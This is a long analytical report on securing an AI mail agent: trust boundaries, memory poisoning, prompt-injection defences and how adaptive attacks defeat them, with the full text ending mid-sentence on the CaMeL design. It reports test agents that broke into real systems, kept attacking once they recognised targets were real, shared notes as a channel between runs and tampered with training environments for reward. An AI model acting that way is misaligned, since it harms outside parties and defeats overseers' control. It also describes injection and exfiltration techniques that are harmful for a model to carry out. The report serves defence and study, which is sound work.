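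Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish when an attacker inserts text from when it takes effect. In 31 of the 34 attacks they classify as poisoning an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, the text takes effect when the agent recalls or retrieves it. A test that covers only one session can miss such an attack.

One solution is to save each note with the integrity and secrecy labels of the context in which the agent wrote it. This could be very restrictive for the mail agent, because most of what it learns comes from outside mail. Most of its notes would therefore be untrusted, and loading even one at the start of a session would remove many of the agent's permissions. The firm could reduce the problem by loading a note only when the sender it came from writes again. It could also limit notes to fixed fields, such as a preferred delivery day, although that would exclude much of what makes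 memory useful. Neither measure makes bank details from a stranger reliable, so an employee would still have to confirm them with the supplier.

Recording each note's source also helps the firm clean up after an attack. Without that record, the firm can't tell which notes to delete or which later notes the agent based on them, and may have to discard every note. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to cleanup. Of the 452 safeguards in Truong-Le and colleagues' survey, 14 repair a compromised system and only two support recovery after an incident.

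It is also hard to filter out poisoned text when the agent retrieves it. In the AgentPoison attack, an attacker plants text in the documents an agent consults, and the text affects the agent when a matching query retrieves it. The survey covers tests of two defences, one that looks for statistically unusual text and one that rephrases the query. Truong-Le and colleagues rate the protection from both as limited.

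### A clean summary of a hostile e-mail

The firm might try to protect itself by splitting the mail agent in two. A summariser with no tools reads each message and passes a summary to a sending agent, which can search the records and reply but never sees the original. The summariser writes ordinary prose, whereas Costa and colleagues' quarantined model can return only an answer in a fixed format, such as a weekday.

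Suppose a stranger e-mails a firm to ask for the delivery address on another customer's account. The summariser might follow instructions hidden in the e-mail, but even an accurate summary can cause harm. If it says that the correspondent would like the delivery address for that account, the sending agent receives a short, polite request from another part of the firm's own system, with nothing suspicious in the wording.

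If the system treats the summary as untrusted, the sending agent has to handle it like the e-mail. The agent can't search another customer's records on the basis of the summary, so the firm loses much of the automation it wanted. If the system trusts the summary, the summariser becomes the enforcement point between strangers and the customer records. The summariser is hard to defend in that role because it is a language model reading text that strangers wrote.

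It seems better to keep the distrust by default and relax it only for particular pieces of information. The summariser could choose from a fixed list of enquiry types, and ordinary software could supply the verified sender's account number. The sending agent could then answer common questions and pass the rest to an employee.

Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't settle the question. Let $P_0$ be what the employee may do, $P_1$ what she delegates to the agent that coordinates the work, and $P_2$ what that agent passes on to the sending agent. A system that only narrows permissions ensures that

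$$P_2 \subseteq P_1 \subseteq P_0$$

The formula limits what the sending agent may do but doesn't account for whose text influenced the agent. With a valid permission to send one reply, the agent could still send something a stranger requested. The system therefore has to pass on the labels as well as the permissions.

This is harder between organisations. If a supplier's agent writes to the mail agent, a signature can show which company's agent sent the message, but the firm can't see what that agent had read first. The firm could accept the supplier's labels and trust that they are correct, or treat the message like any other outside e-mail. The second option is safer but limits what the two agents can do without a person.

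There is still fairly little research on agents that mislead one another. Truong-Le and colleagues found 18 such attacks in 12 papers. In some of this research, messages that look harmless individually combine into malicious behaviour, so checking each message on its own would not be enough.

### What the 2026 survey counted

Truong-Le and colleagues use "trust boundary" broadly, for any point where content, authority or state moves between entities with different privileges or assumptions about trust. They name seven key boundaries, all of which can occur in the mail agent:

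| Boundary | Example in the mail agent |
|---|---|
| External content to context | A stranger's e-mail enters the context window |
| Retrieval to agent | The search returns a customer's file |
| Memory to session | The agent loads a note it saved three weeks ago |
| Agent to tool | The agent asks the outgoing mail service to send a reply |
| Agent to runtime | The agent runs the attachment converter on the firm's server |
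| Agent to agent | The summariser passes its text to the sending agent |
| Registry to developer | A programmer installs a tracking tool from a public directory |

Rajagopalan and Rao's four boundaries (prompts, tools, data and context) don't include separate ones for the runtime, other agents or the directories where developers get components. Neither list includes the boundary that the stranger's request crosses, between one customer and another, so a reviewer still has to ask on whose behalf each action is taken.

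Truong-Le and colleagues' survey covers 98 of 186 candidate sources, including academic papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports, with a cutoff of July 2026. Each source had to describe an attack on an agent in enough technical detail to identify how it worked, what harm it caused or what might prevent it. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) followed a more transparent procedure in *LLM in the Middle*, an earlier review of language model security. They started with 2,217 search results, recorded how many they removed at each stage, and ended with 198 references. The 186 candidates in Truong-Le and colleagues' survey were the sources they had collected, not everything their searches returned, so it is harder to judge what they left out.

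Two people independently listed the attacks in these sources. One recorded 280 and the other 251, but only 164 appeared on both lists. The researchers resolved the differences and arrived at 284, a count that depends a good deal on how they decided when two descriptions were the same attack. For attacks on both lists that each person had fully classified, the two chose the same class 79% of the time. They agreed only 41% of the time on which component a safeguard acts on. If people coding the same documents disagree about this, teams drawing trust boundaries may well disagree too.

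Attacks on tools and their interfaces were the largest class (70), followed by prompt injection (57) and attacks through add-on skills and software suppliers (51). The most common combination of entry point and trigger was text in a tool's description that took effect when the model selected or called the tool. These figures cover attacks that researchers and security teams have written about, and do not measure how often attackers use each method.

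The sources linked particular safeguards to particular attacks in 660 cases, but 382 of those links were untested. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of the 278 tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

### Who has to defend a boundary

Several organisations may share responsibility for one boundary. In the parcel-tracking example, one group maintains the protocol, another company may have written the host, the courier runs the server, and the firm decides to connect them. Each may assume that somebody else checks the tool's description.

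SecurityWeek reports that the 28 July 2026 version of MCP moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, and that companies have 12 months to prepare. It makes sense to give deployers some of this work. Only the firm using the mail agent knows which employee may see which customer's file, so a supplier can't write that rule for it. But the firm can't retrain the model, and may not be able to change how a vendor's application combines text from different tools, so it can reasonably take responsibility only for boundaries where it can place a check.

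Vendors' rules for handling flaw reports suggest which boundaries they accept as theirs. Microsoft rates the severity of flaws in AI systems partly by whether an injection exposes another user's data or performs actions with that user's privileges. When Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it included attacks that changed a victim's account or leaked their data, but excluded jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. OpenAI's original bug bounty, from 2023, excluded problems with a model's output unless they verifiably affected the security of a service. In 2026, OpenAI opened a separate safety programme covering third-party injections that reliably hijack a user's agent. Anthropic also handles jailbreaks separately from flaws in its software.

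For all four, a model's failure to follow its instructions does not usually count as a security flaw by itself. A report that the mail agent disclosed another customer's record would be much stronger than a report that an e-mail made it reply rudely. But a vendor could still argue that the firm caused the disclosure by giving the agent too many permissions.

A similar disagreement arose in February 2026, when the security company LayerX reported a problem with extensions for Anthropic's Claude desktop application. A user might install one extension that reads a calendar and another that runs commands on the computer. LayerX showed that text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run a harmful command when the user asked it to deal with recent events. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying it was outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install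 and what permissions to give them. LayerX, which sells security products, argued that the application should have kept text from a low-risk source away from a tool that could control the computer.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for the decision to install a command-running tool, which the user could have refused, than for the connection between the two extensions. A user may not realise that adding the second extension lets anyone who can put an event in the calendar influence commands on the computer. The application handles both the calendar text and the request to run a command, so it is better placed than the user to apply a rule about the combination. As long as Anthropic does not defend that boundary, a firm that uses both extensions has to add its own check or remove one of them.

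## Whether the model itself counts as a threat

The mail agent's boundaries protect customers' files from strangers, tool suppliers and other companies' agents. Whether the firm should also guard against its own model is less obvious. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the consultancy NCC Group, gives an AI model three possible roles in a threat model: an asset that needs protection, a control that provides it, and a threat actor that causes harm.

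The mail agent's model can be an asset, a control and a source of harm at once. It is an asset because the firm may want to keep its standing instructions private, and because a flood of long e-mails could waste the computing power it runs on. It is a control if the firm relies on it to refuse improper requests. It can cause harm because it can search the customer records and send mail. A team that thought of the model only as an asset would secure the server and leave the model's permissions unchanged.

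Since attackers can influence a model through what it reads, nccdavid treats everything the model can reach as exposed to them. An internal interface that only the model calls therefore needs the same permission checks as a public one. nccdavid also advises designers to deny a model any asset they would deny an attacker. Taken literally, this would leave the mail agent with no customer records. In the same analysis, nccdavid gives a more workable rule, which limits the model to what its user may access, much as Brauchler's trust binding does.

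### Compromised, mistaken and unauthorised behaviour

Most of nccdavid's examples involve an attacker, but the mail agent could also disclose a customer's details by mistake. A customer could compromise the agent's behaviour by hiding an instruction in an e-mail that makes the model send him somebody else's file. But even with no attacker, if two customers are called Maria Lopez and one asks for her latest invoice, the model might mistakenly send her the other's.

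Unauthorised behaviour is a separate problem that can occur even when the model understands its task. Suppose an employee asks the agent to collect an overdue payment, and the customer ignores two reminders. The agent finds the address of the customer's employer in her file and writes to the employer about the debt. The letter might get the firm paid, but nobody gave the agent permission to discuss a customer's debts with her employer.

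Suppose the firm's software ties each task to one customer's account. It could then limit what the agent may search and where it may write:

| Measure | Compromised: follows the hidden instruction | Mistaken: confuses two customers | Unauthorised: writes to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hostile text in incoming mail | May prevent it | No effect | No effect |
| Search only the account in hand | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
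| Write only to the address on that account | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

Limits on access help in all three cases, although no single limit covers them all. A rough formula shows why they are more general than the filter. Let $p_c$, $p_m$ and $p_u$ be the chances of compromised, mistaken and unauthorised behaviour over a year. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the model, and $h(a)$ the harm that action $a$ would do. If each kind of behaviour occurs at most once and consists of a single action, then

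$$\text{expected harm} \leq (p_c + p_m + p_u) \cdot \max_{a \in A} h(a)$$

A filter for hostile text lowers only $p_c$. The last factor is the model's blast radius, the most harm it can do once something has gone wrong. The firm can reduce the blast radius by removing the most harmful actions from $A$. The firm doesn't need to know the three chances to do this, and it probably has no good way to estimate them.

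In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information about agent security and similarly divided the risks into those from models that encounter hostile data, insecure models such as poisoned ones, and models whose actions harm security even without hostile input. A poisoned model would make the filter even less effective. If someone had planted a trigger phrase in the training data, an e-mail containing that phrase could set off the harm without including any instruction for the filter to find. The limits on searching and writing would still apply.

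The request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions that organisations already use least privilege and zero trust, which means checking every request wherever it comes from. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that such basic principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

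### Whether the argument needs intent

The argument for listing the model as a source of harm is that it has access to things worth protecting, and nobody can fully predict how it will use that access. Threat models concern actions rather than motives, since a leaked file is just as much of a problem when the component that leaked it had no motive.

Shostack objects to language that gives models human traits or intentions, and he lists this as one of PHANTOM-B's eight threats. He even dislikes the terms "agentic", "reasoning" and "thinking", which he says may be good marketing but can mislead a company's own teams. A designer who thinks of the model as a person may expect it to hold back out of guilt, or expect "Do not do X" to work as it would on an employee. Shostack wonders whether such an instruction might make X more likely, though he offers no evidence.

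The term "threat actor" has the same drawback, because it suggests someone with a plan. A team that took the term literally might look for signs of malice in the mail agent, find none, and leave its permissions unchanged.

However, the argument doesn't need the term "threat actor"; "source of harm" would do just as well. In one of nccdavid's examples, a model shuts down a factory when it detects a danger to life. If it fails to do so, people may die, whether the model is malicious or has malfunctioned. In either case, engineers can add an ordinary check that halts production under conditions known to be dangerous, regardless of the model's output. They can keep the model and adjust it if it stops production too often.

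Unlike a worn valve, though, an agent that can't finish a task by permitted means may keep trying other means, as human attackers do. The team can record this as a fact about the agent's behaviour without deciding whether the model intends anything. Designers then know to test their controls against persistent attempts.

In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, Shostack also criticises a threat model written by a chatbot for opening with assets and likely attackers. Modern practice, he says, starts with the four questions. His criticism bears on nccdavid's approach and is a fair warning against starting by debating whether the model is an asset or an attacker. The mail agent's team can first draw the system, then consider the model's possible roles when it asks what can go wrong.

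### Agents under test that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had assumed that an isolated environment would keep its agents off the public internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic and an outside partner had assumed that their test machines had no internet access, but the machines did, and models got into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access and assumed that agents would keep to their task, but agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

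None of the three attributes the behaviour to text from an outside attacker, so filtering out such text would not have helped. OpenAI's case is the clearest example of unauthorised behaviour, since the agents were looking for answers to the test they had been set. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. (A genie is hardly free of human traits either, but at least the name doesn't imply malice.)

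Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Its prompt told the models that they were in a simulation, and for most of each run they treated real systems as part of the exercise, which looks like a mistake. But Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure.

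To decide whether each run was mistaken or unauthorised, a reviewer would have to establish how the model interpreted its situation. AISI has not yet done this for its own runs and describes the evidence as mixed. The distinction matters less for test design, because both kinds of behaviour would have stayed inside the test if the machines had actually been disconnected from the internet.

The dispute over intent also affects how people read the evidence. One news report said that an OpenAI agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself". In Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, Shostack asks why anyone would assume the notes had that purpose, when a model with a limited context window might just need working notes. He also objects to the word "escape", because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere.

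OpenAI's later investigation partly supports him. It found that agents in training often began by leaving notes as a form of memory, but other agents came across the notes and began using the same place to communicate. A data flow diagram would have covered both uses, because information can pass between any two test runs that can write to and read from the same store, whatever the first note was for.

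These incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often a mail agent would do anything similar. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, while AISI found its 10 in only 122 runs. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, although AISI used it in only 43 of the runs. All three organisations had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers would normally have.

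Task difficulty also seems to matter. OpenAI reports that its test included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those agents discussed through the unauthorised channel. AISI found that the setup of some of its tasks led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve them within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. A firm using a mail agent can at least avoid setting it tasks it has no permitted way to finish, and give it a way to report that it is stuck.

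### Threat models for test and training environments

Anthropic now says that a capable agent is a substantial threat even without access to sensitive information, including in a test range whose fictional contents may make it appear low-risk. The agent may harm people who have no connection with the test, and a team that lists only its own data under "What can go wrong?" will leave them out.

Testers also switch off safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual surrounding software and system prompt. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the incident, but it suggests that a test environment may need stronger containment than the finished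 product.

The three boundaries also failed for different reasons. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes controls that were asserted but never enforced from controls that were enforced but that an agent then broke. Anthropic asserted in its prompt that there was no internet access, but nothing enforced this. OpenAI did enforce its isolation. AISI did neither, because it did not specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone and relied on their training to keep them within the task.

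Anthropic and AISI therefore needed to enforce a boundary that they had only expected to hold. AISI now says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it will require testers to justify internet access each time. OpenAI needed further controls that would hold if the first failed. It recommends overlapping, independent controls, partly because agents can combine weaknesses that look minor when a reviewer assesses each separately. Schneider criticised reviewing an agent component by component for much the same reason.

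OpenAI's case also shows that the set $A$ in the formula above must contain every action the model can actually take, including any it gains by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to restrict it. If a model is good at finding such flaws, $A$ may be larger than the list of permissions on the team's diagram.

A threat model can also go out of date when its diagram hasn't changed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Replacing one model with another doesn't change the diagram, so a team needs some other trigger for reassessing what can go wrong. The simplest is to treat every new model as a design change.

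Someone also has to watch the tests and have the authority to stop them. OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests. An internal team did notice unauthorised internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. When one of the most serious alerts is raised, responders must now pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

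Another reason training environments need threat models is that a model learns from what happens in them. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded for finishing a training task by tampering with its surroundings. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A gap in a training environment can therefore do harm later by making the model more likely to look for gaps in other systems.

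The firm that runs the mail agent doesn't train models, but it will want to test a new one before switching. It might run the model on last year's e-mails, with a standing instruction that replies will not be sent. If the test copy has access to the real outgoing mail service, customers could receive answers to complaints they made a year ago. The firm should connect the test copy to a substitute mail service that saves replies to a file, and replace the customer records with invented ones. Before starting the model, an employee can try to e-mail herself from the test machine, and the firm should delay the test if the message arrives.

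## What makes a defence immature

When Price announced the Black Hat meetup, she described defences against AI threats as less mature and more expensive than those for traditional software. These are separate complaints, and neither means that the defences are weak. A defence's strength is how much harm it prevents. Its cost is the money and time a firm spends on it, plus the tasks the system can no longer do. Its maturity is how much people know about its strength, its cost and the conditions under which it fails.

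Passwords are a weak but mature defence. Criminals steal them every day, but security teams know how this happens and plan for it. Disconnecting a computer from every network is a strong and mature defence, but it is impractical for most purposes. A new filter that has stopped every attack in its inventors' tests may also be strong, but until somebody knows what gets past it, a firm can't tell how much risk remains.

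There is no agreed definition of maturity for AI defences. Five tests cover most of what the mail agent's firm would want to know, and parameterised queries, the usual protection against SQL injection, pass all five:

| Test | How parameterised queries do |
|---|---|
| People know when it fails | It protects values such as a surname. It does nothing for a query that a programmer builds by pasting text together. |
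| It withstands adaptive attacks | An attacker can read the database's manual and still can't turn a surname into a command. |
| Outsiders have confirmed this | People with no stake in the database have attacked it for decades. |
| It runs in production | All the major databases support it. |
| People know what it costs | It takes a little of a programmer's time, and the program loses almost nothing. |

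A mature defence can have gaps, as programmers know when they use a parameterised query, which needs a separate privilege check. The production test is probably the least informative of the five, because firms also run defences that don't work. It still matters because laboratory tests rarely include impatient staff or customers' badly scanned attachments.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

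Filters, classifiers and special training all try to stop a model from following a stranger's text, and all rely on some model's handling of that text. Their inventors have usually tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated such tests on 12 published defences with attacks that they adjusted to each one. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, and the rest target prompt injection. They fall into four groups:

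- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell its sources apart, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a computer has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to detect hostile text.
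- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test phrase to repeat and treats failure as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

Each automated attack used a program that repeatedly proposed a text, scored how well it worked, and changed the promising attempts. One version used the target model's internal numbers to choose the changes, another trained an attacking model by rewarding success, and a third had a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. The researchers also ran a competition for human attackers.

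Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed in every case tested. Attackers could make a model protected by Data Sentinel do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy.

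The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as e-mail and a calendar while reading text that may contain an injection. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
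| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Anyone who tested a filter on that model alone would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the filter. PIGuard resisted the adaptive search on Gemini best, but it also removed harmless text, so the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it did so quickly, with a median of 46 attempts or fewer to the first success for every defence.

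More than 500 people entered the competition for human attackers, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person beat each of the 29. That comparison favours the humans, because many of them tried each scenario while the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

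These results show that reported rates near zero were misleading. They are weaker evidence about what a stranger could do to a particular firm, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources. For example, the search used against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score that a text was hostile, whereas a stranger who writes to the mail agent sees only the reply.

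*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which could not see the model or the defence and learned only how often each text succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model used those results to write a new text. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. So a weaker attacker succeeds less often, and how much less often depends heavily on the model behind the filter.

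How well a defence works also depends on the user's request. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. An employee who tells the mail agent to do what the supplier asks is making the second kind of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that an injection in this kind of task needn't look like an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions misses it.

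Of the five tests, filters do well only on production use and, to some extent, cost. Outsiders have examined them closely, but mostly to show that they fail, and nobody can list in advance which wordings will get through. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks as part of a broader defence.

### Reading a success rate

Developers now publish figures for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. A single percentage from a system card means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. All $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

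$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of getting past a defence, a stranger who can send the mail agent 100 malicious e-mails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

A test with no successful attacks also needs care, because a low rate can easily produce a clean run by luck. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, a tester can ask which value of $p$ would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

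$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 independent tests in which no attack succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below about 1%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios in which it controlled a web browser. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the same confidence level.

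Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The published figures make it possible to check this:

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
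| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The company Gray Swan tests AI systems by attacking them. The measured figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the last two.

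In every row the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose half of a firm's tasks resist every attack, and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts an attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of tasks instead of 63%, and the figure will never pass 50%. This lower average is little reassurance to the firm, because an attacker can stop wasting attempts on the resistant half and concentrate on the other half, where the success rate is higher than the average.

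### How attackers change the odds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate but still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

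For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the models didn't become harder to attack as the competition went on. When the researchers repeated a selection of these attacks, each on the model it had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One family of 63 nearly identical attack texts covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

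The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore comes from a crowd of people searching for an attack, many of them with little experience. Someone who copies an attack that has already worked is far more likely to succeed. This invalidates the first calculation, because $p$ rises sharply once the attacker learns something, and one person's discovery can raise it for everyone else.

It also breaks the second one, because the bound of $3/n$ holds for attacks like those in the test, drawn in the same proportions, and attackers don't draw their attacks from the defender's test set. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack never got past PIGuard. More tests with that attack would have lowered the calculated bound further, but their adaptive attacker would still have succeeded 28% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests, warning that an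 absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since the competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But the rates also understate how often models carried out the harmful action, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model's final answer also concealed it from the user. The most robust models carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but often revealed it afterwards. Concealment would matter less for the mail agent in its first design, because no employee reads the reply before the agent sends it.

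### What the 2026 system cards show

Model developers have made progress. On the later Gray Swan benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. According to the figures that Schneier quotes, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model did best, though an outside company designed the benchmark. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks made on that developer's models in the competition. Developers may use these in training, so part of the improvement could be specific to the kind of attack that Gray Swan collects.

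Resistance to attack can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. The mail agent's firm can't learn much about e-mail from either result.

Scores from different tests can't be compared directly either. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. In May 2026 the company reported 31.5% and 0.5% for the later Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. The rise from 8.0% to 31.5% probably reflects a harder test rather than a weaker model, since Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors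 in the same table. The safeguards seem to provide most of the protection in the newer test, so a firm that runs the model without them on its own machines can't assume it will get the lower figure.

OpenAI's published tests have been narrower. VentureBeat reports that the card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks arriving through connectors, which link the model to other services. The later GPT-5.6 card included more tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), it showed few failures when an attacker typed into the chat and more when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, which is the kind of attack the mail agent faces.

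On the five tests, the best trained models now do better than the separate filters. They run in production, users lose few tasks because of them, and people outside the developer attack them regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several further rounds of the Gray Swan competition and a public bounty for attacks on agents running with their production software. A firm still can't get a description of the e-mails that will fool the model. A rate of 0.2% doesn't identify them, and the next version of the model may fail on different ones.

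### Six patterns for limiting what hostile text can do

Another group of defences assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and arranges the surrounding software so that this does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give one principle for doing this. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents:

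| Pattern | How the mail agent might use it | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few prepared replies and never sees what the tools return | Trigger the wrong prepared reply |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens any mail | Change the wording of a message that the plan includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each e-mail and answers only whether it is a complaint | Put its own e-mail in the wrong pile |
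| Dual model | A model without tools drafts a reply, and the main model sends the draft without reading it | Change the draft |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and the program handles the mail | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes a customer's wording once the model has turned it into a search | Influence the search |

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. FIDES, the system that labels everything an agent reads, borrowed the pattern's quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, and its variables, which hide that text from the main model.

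Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an assistant that handles e-mail and a calendar. They argue that the assistant can usually choose its steps before it reads any mail, so committing to a plan does little to limit it. Costa and colleagues found some support for this when they sorted AgentDojo's tasks. Only 5% of the office tasks required the agent to read data before it could choose its next step. In banking, though, the figure was 43.8%, often because the task was to read a document and follow its instructions.

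The argument is more convincing when the mail agent works for an employee. When the agent answers incoming mail on its own, the stranger's e-mail is the request, so the agent can't plan a reply before reading it. The firm could use an action selector for routine enquiries, but the replies wouldn't fit every customer.

Even for an employee, a fixed plan leaves the contents of messages open to attack. If the agent drafts a reply to a hostile e-mail, the e-mail can make the agent hide private information in the reply using invisible characters. The employee may approve the draft without noticing anything wrong.

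### How CaMeL works, and what it leaves out

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a dual model with labels. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Suppose an employee tells the mail agent to send this month's invoice to the address that a customer, Maria, gives in her latest e-mail. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design, the work would go like this:

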